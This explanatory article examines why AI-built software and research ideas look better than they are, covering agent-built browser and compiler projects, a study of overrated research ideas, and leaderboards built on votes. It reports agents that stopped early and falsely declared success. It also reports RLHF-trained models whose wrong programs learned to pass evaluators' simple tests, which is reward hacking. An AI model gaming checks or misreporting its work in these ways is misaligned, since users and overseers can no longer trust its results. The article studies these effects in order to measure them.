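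SWB has about 400,000 lines of code, plus 500,000 lines of tests, and its JavaScript works well enough for many sites. On the BBC's page, all 2,745 elements are within two pixels of their positions in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. Rašić regularly uses SWB to read websites, which is much better evidence than a screenshot, though it still has trouble with complex web apps. He hasn't read the code, because he doesn't know Rust, and reports no maintenance problems so far. He also uses SWB to open random links, which is good for privacy because it deletes all cookies when he closes it. But reading pages comfortably is no evidence that the browser would withstand a malicious one.

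### A compiler that had to pass other people's tests

A C compiler turns programs written in C into instructions a processor can carry out. Much of the world's basic software, including Linux, is written in C. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write one in Rust. They worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and used only Rust's standard library. The model usage cost just under $20,000.

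Carlini reported that the compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processors. It also compiled the database programs SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, the standard free C compiler.

These test results make the claim easier to check than Cursor's. A compiler test is a small program with a known right answer. The tester compiles it, runs it and compares the output, so polish can't hide a wrong answer. People wrote GCC's tests long before Claude existed, to find faults in a different compiler, so Carlini couldn't pick the ones that suited his. Anyone can download the compiler and the tests to check the 99% figure.

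Browsers also have public test suites, such as the Web Platform Tests. Readers would have learned more from a score on these tests, even a bad one, than from the line count in Lin's announcement.

The agents could see which tests failed and worked on them until they passed, so the high score partly measures how well the compiler fits those tests. Carlini had earlier given the same project to the previous model, Opus 4.5, which produced a compiler that could pass large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

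Linux was a harder test for the Opus 4.6 agents, and they got stuck on it at first. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures that agents can divide among themselves, but compiling Linux is one enormous task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random remainder with Claude's compiler. If the finished system worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the program recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the files causing the failure. Different agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

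A human came up with this clever piece of engineering. Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The compiler is therefore strong evidence of what agents can do when an expert builds such a system and a finished product exists to compare against. Rašić's agent could likewise run a test in Chromium and copy the behaviour, but no such reference exists for a program that hasn't been built yet.

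### The limitations, and what others found

Carlini published a list of the compiler's faults along with its successes. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it handed this stage to GCC, which Carlini called cheating. The agents' assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and he had used GCC's in the demonstration video. The compiled programs ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. The compiler also couldn't build every project, so it was "not yet a drop-in replacement for a real compiler".

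He had tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes often broke something else. Stricter automatic checks for this helped, but he judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Outsiders could start testing at once, and they found faults that weren't on the list. Regehr, a researcher known for work on compiler testing, used YARPGen, a tool that generates random C programs. Claude's compiler compiled several of these programs without reporting an error, but the compiled versions gave wrong answers. One program only had to divide 3,357,492,005 by 3, drop the remainder and print the result.

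Regehr asked another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, to fix each bug as it appeared. After 11 fixes, around 200,000 more random programs revealed no wrong translations, and an overnight run with a second generator, Csmith, found none either. Csmith had already exposed more than 325 bugs in mainstream compilers, including GCC, by 2011, so wrong translations are not unique to Claude's compiler, and the small number of fixes it needed is more surprising.

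Measurements of how fast the compiled programs run vary widely. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran compiled a simulator of a simple computer and got correct output every time. The program ran 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version but 12% faster than its unoptimised one, which is better than Carlini's own description. Another benchmark, *CCC vs GCC*, ran a series of database operations in SQLite. They took about ten seconds with GCC's unoptimised version and over two hours with Claude's, 737 times as long. This extreme result comes from one set of operations and may not be typical, but users can't tell in advance how much their own program will slow down. In the same benchmark, a Linux build failed at the last stage, when the linker joins the compiled files.

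Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and was still generally impressed.

### Why public demonstrations favour polish

Carlini and Cursor both published their code, which is more than many companies do. Outsiders could judge one project better than the other mostly because of what else each published, and the usual incentives favour publishing as Cursor did.

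The maker of a demonstration chooses its task. Lin liked browsers because they are ambitious and well specified, and Willison pointed out that people can see how well one is working. This helped the agents too, because they could compare screenshots of their pages with a correct sample. Visible results also made the project unusually good to show. An equally difficult program that moves payments between banks would have given Cursor nothing to film. Carlini, too, chose a task that suits coding agents particularly well. Its thousands of ready-made tests make the work easy for outsiders to check, but they also let the agents check it themselves.

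The developer of a prototype chooses which run to publicize. Lin had been working on the browser since November, first with single agents that stopped early and declared success, then with swarms of agents that interfered with each other's work. Cursor announced the week-long run that went well. Lin described the failures openly, but the screen recording could only show what worked.

The maker also decides what goes into the recording. For a video released in December 2023, Google's staff gave its Gemini model still images and typed prompts, but the video made the model seem to chat with a person about drawings and objects as they appeared on a table. The model's answers were real, but the video misled viewers about how quickly and independently it had produced them. The compiler in Carlini's video also had help from GCC, which he mentioned in the text.

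After a demonstration is released, the numbers spread faster than the details, because "three million lines in a week" needs no explanation and 34 compiler errors mean little to most people. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* said in its headline that the swarm "delivers a working browser". In February, Software Improvement Group was still crediting the swarm with more than three million lines in a week. Truell's post with the big numbers also contained his most accurate words, "kind of works".

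A maker who wants outsiders to be able to check a demonstration can publish five things:

- The code, at the exact version that appears in the recording. FastRender's code was public from the start, but nobody outside Cursor knew which of its thousands of commits to try.
- Build steps that somebody has followed on a different computer. Willison needed five short commands, and Cursor could have avoided much of the argument by including them on the first day.
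- The failed runs, with the number of attempts and some examples of what still doesn't work. Carlini's failure with the 16-bit code tells other engineers more about Opus 4.6 than another successful program would have.
- Any human help. This covers the instructions, the tests and the choice of libraries as well as corrections along the way. Rašić published the ground rules for SWB and has the agent keep a record of everything it draws on.
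- The cost, in money and working hours. Carlini's $20,000 covers the model but not his own time. Cursor gave no price for FastRender, and Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

Cursor itself moved in this direction. In July, Lin (2026) wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser had succeeded as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". For the next experiment, Cursor had swarms rebuild SQLite from its documentation and scored them on hidden tests. A redesigned swarm using Grok 4.5 passed 80% of the tests after four hours. The swarm design from the browser project, given the same model and time limit, got out of control, and Cursor had to pause it before the second hour.

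## Experiments in which people judged AI work before checking it

Nobody recorded how good people thought FastRender or ArtCraft was before testers tried them, so we don't know how far people misjudged them. Measuring such errors requires an experiment in which people rate a piece of work before its actual quality is tested. One particularly careful experiment of this kind used research ideas rather than software, but a research proposal resembles a demonstration in that it describes an experiment that goes to plan.

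### Ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ideas from 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Every idea had to be a new prompting technique, meaning a better way to instruct a language model, for instance to reduce social bias in its answers.

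Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. They gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They tended to find the AI ideas more exciting, but the overall scores were about the same. An AI model had first rewritten all the proposals in one style, so better prose doesn't explain the difference. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing.

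Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement (0.854) and barely with feasibility (0.097). Of the 49 researchers, 37 had thought of their ideas on the spot, so the human ideas were not their best.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how good the ideas were by having 43 researchers carry them out. They assigned 19 human and 24 AI ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so nobody could pick the ideas that looked best. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the test data, but not the method. Another 58 experts scored the papers and code, again without knowing which ideas came from humans and which from AI.

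| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria, all by statistically significant margins. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

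Si and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what reviewers could see. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One said that the result was "pretty hard to predict" and that everything depended on the experiments. Almost all reviewers who saw results took them into account. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers who saw results also noticed heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with earlier methods, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

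Some AI proposals called for work that was impractical to carry out. One planned to have native speakers of several languages rate the results, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized that choice. Researchers made this substitution for six AI ideas and for none of the ideas written by people. Leaving out those six didn't change the study's conclusions.

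Uneven effort is also an unlikely explanation. Researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the code quality of both groups of projects equally and found them about equally faithful to the original ideas.

Chance probably accounts for part of the fall. Across all the ideas in the 2024 study, the AI ideas led the human ones by 0.38 points on expected effectiveness, but they led by 1.17 among the ideas that researchers later carried out. Reviews of proposals are noisy. When two groups of reviewers picked out the best and worst ideas, they agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An unusually large lead would therefore probably have shrunk in a second round of reviews, without any experiment. This could explain up to about 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two falls, leaving about a point unexplained.

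The study covers only prompting techniques, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. Newer models do better at some of this work. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each carried out 50 of their own ideas, and the best ideas beat the original solution. That result reflects only the best ideas and doesn't show whether people could have picked them out beforehand.

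In a more recent comparison, *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers were less impressed from the start. They scored AI proposals 20 points below real papers from 2026 on expected success but only 4 points below on presentation, so they seem to have noticed that the ideas were weaker than the writing. However, they also flagged 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, and may have marked the proposals down for that.

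### Training on human approval

The research ideas leave open why AI work should appeal to reviewers more than it deserves. One possible reason is a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works in three steps:

1. A language model answers many questions, and people rate the answers or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will approve of.
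3. The first model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The training program then adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, and repeats this many times.

The method rewards approval, which is only as good as the raters' ability to spot mistakes:

P(approved) = P(correct) × P(approved | correct) + P(wrong) × P(approved | wrong)

Training can raise approval by making more answers correct, which is what developers want. But it can also make people more likely to approve wrong answers.

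Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this factor in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now long out of date. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

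For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and one on public votes comparing chatbots. For programming, they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the students, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a trial run.

The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. It includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

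| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, by 14.3 percentage points in programming, while the models hardly got more answers right.

The training had in effect rewarded programs for working on ordinary inputs. Afterwards, wrong programs more often passed the simple tests that evaluators thought of. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate, named parts, and they contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test its evaluator wrote. A wrong program from before the training passed 58.3%, but the evaluator easily found the fault.

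As a control, the researchers trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled evaluators far less often.

### A dispute about the reading task

The reading results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages off after a few hundred words. In about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward models were given none of the passage. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

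When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of its problem descriptions cut short. They wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect in that task.

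In the LessWrong version, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the original researchers replied that many companies also shorten texts in training, and that a reward model without the passage is realistic because people with little time can't check a long text either. The second argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, and the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice. The reading figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. The programming result is more credible, though it comes from only ten evaluators and a very crude reward.

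Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later provided cleaner evidence in *RLHS*. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given right after the conversation and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. An AI model supplied the ratings, but 200 people tested the assistants. Each person had to buy a product that met a requirement, such as a television with a certain resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant.

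Right after the conversation, people rated the assistant trained on immediate approval only slightly higher than the other, at 3.74 versus 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, its rating dropped to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Of the people who used the assistant trained on immediate approval, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% of those who used the other.

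### Changing only the presentation

These experiments don't isolate the effect of polish, because the human and AI ideas differed in content, and training changed the models' answers as well as their tone. A clean test would vary how a piece of AI work looks while keeping its quality fixed.

Researchers have run related experiments with short answers rather than prototypes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. However, in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of a chatbot's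 answers predicted how much it persuaded people.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of a GPT-5.4-mini chatbot. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. When 198 people used the chatbot to improve their emails, the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had. Yet across this and a second experiment, in which 200 people discussed policy, users found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than the others. The flattering versions were no more popular than the one without special instructions.

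Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on software prototypes. In the closest one, *Usable but Conventional* (2026), people rated interface designs made by AI tools and by a human researcher, and the ratings differed little between the two. But the participants only saw still images, and the designs differed in more than polish. The older experiments with simulated phones and cash machines did vary appearance separately, but participants were asked about ease of use, not about whether the program would work reliably.

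Researchers could easily run the missing experiment. They could take a booking app with known faults, make one plain and one polished version, and ask people how likely each was to get through a busy Saturday without failing. The halo effect suggests that people would rate the polished version higher, but not by how much. Public votes on AI answers can't settle this because, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) points out, good formatting may bias voters or may be part of what makes an answer better.

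### Time, expertise or training

People may misjudge AI work because they lack time or expertise, or because the AI's training has selected for work that persuades them.

Evaluators in the reading task had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain by itself why they accepted more wrong answers afterwards. The programming students made more mistakes on the later programs, although they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540). In an older experiment on checking factual claims, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), time spent and accuracy were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.099), though people may have spent longest on the hardest claims. More time would not have helped much with the research proposals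 either, since rereading a proposal can't reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

The reviewers of those proposals misjudged them even though all were active researchers. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested expert judgment more directly by giving NLP experts descriptions of two methods from published research and asking which had worked better. The majority view of five experts was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, which is about chance, though with so few pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Mathematical complexity often misled them into choosing the worse method. Since these methods came from conference papers, the difficulty isn't specific to AI-generated ideas. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of earlier research got 64.4% of the same pairs right, so the descriptions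 probably contained clues that the experts missed.

The best evidence for the effect of training comes from the shopping assistants and from the control models that learned from correct answers. In both cases, the researchers changed what the training rewarded, and people were misled less. We can't infer from this how large the effect is in today's commercial models, whose developers also use many other training methods.

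Selection for approval can also happen after training. For the research ideas, the AI system wrote 4,000 proposals per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and then ranked them. Si and colleagues chose the ranking method for its ability to tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones, so it favoured proposals that reviewers would like, including some that merely read well. Each human researcher submitted only one idea. This difference may be one reason the AI ideas' scores fell so far, although the study didn't test it. Someone who asks a coding agent for ten versions of an app and keeps the best-looking one selects in much the same way.

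## Leaderboards based on votes and screenshots

Some public leaderboards rank AI models by having visitors vote between apps the models built. The company Arena, formerly LMArena, opened the best-known one, WebDev Arena, in December 2024. Its successor, Code Arena, opened in November 2025, according to InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* (2025). A rival site, Design Arena, also ranks models by visitors' votes. Such votes could reward polish more than working software, and several recent benchmarks help show how much they do.

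### From a prompt to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", and two unnamed models each build an app. After trying both apps, the visitor votes for one, calls it a tie or says that both are bad. On the current site, the voting buttons appear only after the visitor has opened both previews, though a glance at each is enough. Arena wants this single vote to reflect the app's design, whether it works, how easy it is to use and how well it fits the request.

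To turn votes into ratings, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the scale that Arena shares with chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

On 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1654, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1593. With a 61-point lead, Claude should win about 59% of votes between the two (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−61/400))). GLM-5.2 would still win about two in five, and it costs less than a tenth as much.

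Fitting the ratings means running this calculation backwards. If model A won 59 of 100 votes against model B, and there were no other data, the rating gap that best fits the votes would be 400 × log₁₀(59 ÷ 41), or about 63 points. With 90 models, a computer searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely.

Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful. If every model's apps became twice as reliable, the ratings might not change at all, so a buyer can't tell from a high rating how many of a model's apps work. The "both bad" votes contain some of that information. In an early analysis of WebDev Arena, 18% of votes were "both bad", often because a model had used a code library that didn't exist or had written code that wouldn't compile. But Arena counts these votes as ties, so they hardly affect the ranking.

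### What a voter can notice

Voters will notice a blank page, a button that does nothing or a chess piece that can't move. They are much less likely to find out whether a chess game allows castling after the king has moved, because they would have to know the rule and think to test it.

Occasional faults can still affect the ratings, because each voter's short look is weak evidence but the ratings combine thousands of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each action in a model's apps has a 2% chance of exposing a fault, and a voter tries five actions. The chance of seeing a fault is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If every voter who sees one votes for the other app, a model that would otherwise have won half its votes wins about 45%, which lowers its rating by about 33 points.

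Collecting more votes won't lower the rating for faults that a voter working alone can't run into, such as the hairdresser's double booking.

WebDev Arena couldn't have tested for such faults anyway, because its instructions told each model to put all the code in one file. They also asked for an expert programmer who was a "great UI/UX designer". Willison pointed out that the arena was really a test of one particular set of web tools. Code Arena now lets models build apps with databases and servers, so a voter may get a booking app that actually stores bookings, but voters usually still try the apps alone.

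The instructions also affected the ratings in a way that had little to do with skill. WebDev Arena required models to return their code in a fixed format. In Arena's tests, every model scored higher without this requirement, by up to 89 points, which is more than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2.

### Correcting for length and formatting

The best measurements of how presentation affects votes come from Arena's older leaderboard for written answers, Chatbot Arena. In 2024 its operators, then a research group called LMSYS, suspected that some models were winning votes with long, neatly formatted answers. Their correction, called style control, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

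P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), the β values are the models' strengths, z is a difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to that difference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) divides the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length and normalises the result. An extra 20 tokens therefore count for far more when the other answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500. The other three style features are the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

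Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, while the largest of the other three, for lists, was 0.031. If the normalised unit is one standard deviation, being longer by one standard deviation raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to about 56%. This is a modest effect on one vote, but many models had nearly the same rating. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their ranks.

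Grok-2-mini's original rank wasn't necessarily wrong, because longer answers may really be more useful. LMSYS acknowledged this and wanted to run randomised trials. Wu and Aji avoid the problem in *Style Over Substance* by using answers with known flaws. They found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Later corrections cover more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time. Arena now publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but only one version for web apps. A correction for apps would be much harder to define, because a clear layout is part of what makes an app good, while bold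 type in a chat answer is mostly decoration.

### Llama 4 and the rules for entering

In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second in Chatbot Arena. Voters had rated an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and updated their rules. The released version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

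Weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the arena before the launch. When a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck. If the ratings of 27 equally good versions vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The arena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, that the paper contained factual errors, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use would make no sense.

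The luck in such a score fades as the released model collects new votes, but an advantage from chatty answers persists because new voters like them too. This makes the first Llama 4 episode more relevant to web apps than the argument about private testing. A developer can tune a model to build apps that win votes, and its score will stay high as new votes come in.

Arena's current rules would exclude the experimental Llama. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, only models generally available to the public can appear on the leaderboard. The company has also published its ranking code and part of its data, and logged all changes to its method since July 2025.

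Arena has also started to look at behaviour more directly. After analysing over 250,000 prompts, it split its web ranking into seven categories, because a landing page and a physics simulation need different skills. It plans to report execution success separately from visual quality. A newer ranking, for agents, includes a score for how often their commands fail. Arena revised that score in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It is also studying AI agents that judge apps by using them.

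### Apps that match the picture

In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well an app's looks predict its behaviour. They gave six models screenshots of 95 web apps, about six per app, and asked them to reproduce each one as a running app. The models had to work out what the buttons should do from the screenshots alone.

The visual score compares the size, text, position and colour of each block on the page with the original. The interaction score covers functions that the screenshots imply, and gives harder ones more weight. A menu that opens has a weight of 1, a filter that changes a list has a weight of 2, and a shopping cart that keeps its contents on the next page has a weight of 3. A function that works gets its full weight, and one that partly works gets half. An app with a working menu, a partly working filter and a cart that doesn't work would get (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6,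 or 33 out of 100.

| Model | Visual score | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.3 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.5 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 33.2 | 4.6 |

Gemini's and Claude's apps looked about equally close to the originals, but Claude's interaction score was 4.5 times as high. In one pair of online shops, a tester pressed "Add to Cart" twice and then opened the cart. Only Claude's shop had updated the cart, although Gemini's looked more like the original. Every model scored poorly on keeping information from one page to the next. Claude scored 15.8 out of 100, and no other model scored above 3.5.

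The low interaction scores probably understate what the models can do. A model told to reproduce a picture may draw a cart button that does nothing, because nobody asked for a working cart. The main scores also come from an AI judge that read the code and looked at screenshots without clicking anything. People tested the functions by hand on 45 of the apps. When the judge and the testers both considered a function present, they agreed on how well it worked 81.8% of the time. They also ranked the six models in the same order.

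*WebRISE* (2026) avoids both problems by telling the models what the page should do and then having an agent use the finished page. It describes each of its 442 tasks as a set of states and the transitions between them. In a shop, one state might be a cart with one item selected, and deselecting that item would be a transition. A transition passes only if the agent can reach the starting state and carry out the action, and the page then changes correctly. In one failed case, the tick disappeared from the item, but the total price stayed the same and the checkout button still worked.

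Visual quality has a separate score, which was a poor guide to behaviour. When 14 models worked from written descriptions alone, Kimi K2.6 scored 83.1 for looks and Claude Opus 4.6 only 56.6, yet they passed nearly the same share of transitions (44.6% and 43.3%). The most extreme case was a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which scored 80.8 for looks but passed only 15.5% of transitions when its instructions included a text sketch of the layout. Good looks and good behaviour did sometimes occur together. GPT-5.5 ranked first for both on the written descriptions, and its best result with any kind of instructions, 65.6% of transitions, was the highest of any model.

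Even this kind of test misses many faults. *WebRISE* caught 16 of 25 faults planted in working pages. An older method that checks the result of single actions caught 8 by a generous standard and 1 by a strict one.

### What people prefer after using the apps

An app's polished appearance can hide faults in how it works, but voters use the apps as well as look at them. In *From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025), the services Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio each built apps from the same 96 prompts. The 205 raters tried two apps separately, rated each one, then compared them side by side.

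The services ranked in opposite orders for ease of use when people rated the apps separately and when they compared them side by side. In the separate ratings, Replit's apps scored highest (3.85 out of 5), followed by Bolt's (3.81) and Firebase's (3.68). Firebase won 42.5% of its side-by-side comparisons, Bolt 31.7% and Replit 26.0%.

Ortiz and colleagues conclude that only side-by-side comparisons are reliable for this purpose. Those comparisons did show clearer differences, but not necessarily in ease of use. Seeing two screens side by side encourages people to compare looks, and Firebase's lead over Bolt was largest on the two questions about appearance. Its lead on ease of use may therefore be partly a halo effect. People gave the separate ratings right after using each app, but the differences between those ratings were small and mostly not statistically significant.

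The 1,071 valid comparisons also left out the worst failures, because a comparison counted only if both apps had appeared on the screen. Raters reported that only about two thirds of the apps appeared, though some of the others may have failed because the researchers moved them to a different hosting service.

The study acknowledges that short sessions can't measure how an app holds up over months of use, how accessible it is or how hard it is to maintain. Its automatic checks were also too shallow to find unsafe default settings or race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events, such as the double booking).

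### Votes that agree with a tester

The best evidence that votes do reflect working functions comes from *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers had an AI agent explore apps as a software tester would, because they were concerned about benchmarks that give credit for code nobody can use. If a button on the first page is broken, the features behind it may exist in the code but be unreachable.

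The tool records which parts of the program have run. When three actions in a row run no new code, a second AI model reads the unused code and suggests what to try next. Other AI judges then score the app from the record of what happened. The overall score gives equal weight to looks, usability and how well the app meets the request.

On 197 pairs of apps from Tencent's internal copy of Code Arena, this score matched the human voters' choice 168 times, or 85.3%. Guessing would match about 50%, and with this many pairs the true rate is probably between 80% and 90%. When the two apps' scores were far apart, the score and the voters agreed on 49 of 50 pairs. Such close agreement with a score based mostly on use and requirements would be surprising if voters cared only about looks.

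The one exception was a Sudoku game. One version looked polished but crashed when the player tried to start, and the other looked sparse but worked. The voter preferred the one that crashed. One vote proves little about voters in general, but this one wasn't careless, because six annotators had reviewed every vote and corrected the ones they thought irresponsible.

That review is also a reason not to read 85.3% as the accuracy of ordinary voters, because the corrected votes were probably more careful than the originals. A third of the benchmark's score is for looks, so some of the agreement must be about looks.

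*WebCraftBench* ranked 17 models in much the same order as Code Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Liu and colleagues also found that average looks and average usability correlated at 0.85 across models, so even a leaderboard based purely on looks would have put the models in roughly the right order. The agreement with Code Arena is therefore weaker support for the votes than it seems. Across individual apps, the correlation between looks and usability was only 0.36. A company choosing a model can learn quite a lot from a leaderboard that rewards polish, but the hairdresser, who has to judge one app, learns much less from its polish.

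### Edge cases and later changes

The agreement between voters and the tester is weak evidence about faults that neither could find. *WebCraftBench* covers only the part of an app that runs in the browser, and its agent, like a voter, uses the app alone. *WebRISE* also excludes logins, databases and several people using an app at once.

Running nearly all the code doesn't solve this. In a trial on Claude Opus 5's apps, the agent reached a median of 94.3% of the functions. But the hairdresser's app checks for a free slot on every booking, so the tool would mark that check as covered after the first customer and never find the double booking.

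The number of edge cases a benchmark finds also depends on whether it tests requirements the user didn't state. GPT-5.5 met 94.6% of the functional criteria in *WebCraftBench* but only 62.3% of the requirements in *WebRISE* when it worked from written descriptions. The scores aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5.5 worked as a coding agent in the first test and wrote a single page in the second. But the requirements also differ. *WebCraftBench* tests only what the user asked for, while more than half of the checks in *WebRISE* are for things users take for granted, such as a cart total that changes when an item is removed.

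Votes are weaker still as evidence about maintenance. Code Arena lets visitors ask for changes before they vote, so they may catch a regression that appears within the session, but they don't have to work with the code afterwards. Two apps with identical screens would get the same votes even if one had tidy code and the other had the cancellation rule copied into five places. Someone has to change both apps to find out which is easier to change, as in EvoWeb, a benchmark in which agents extend existing web apps.

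## Maintainers review code that had passed its tests

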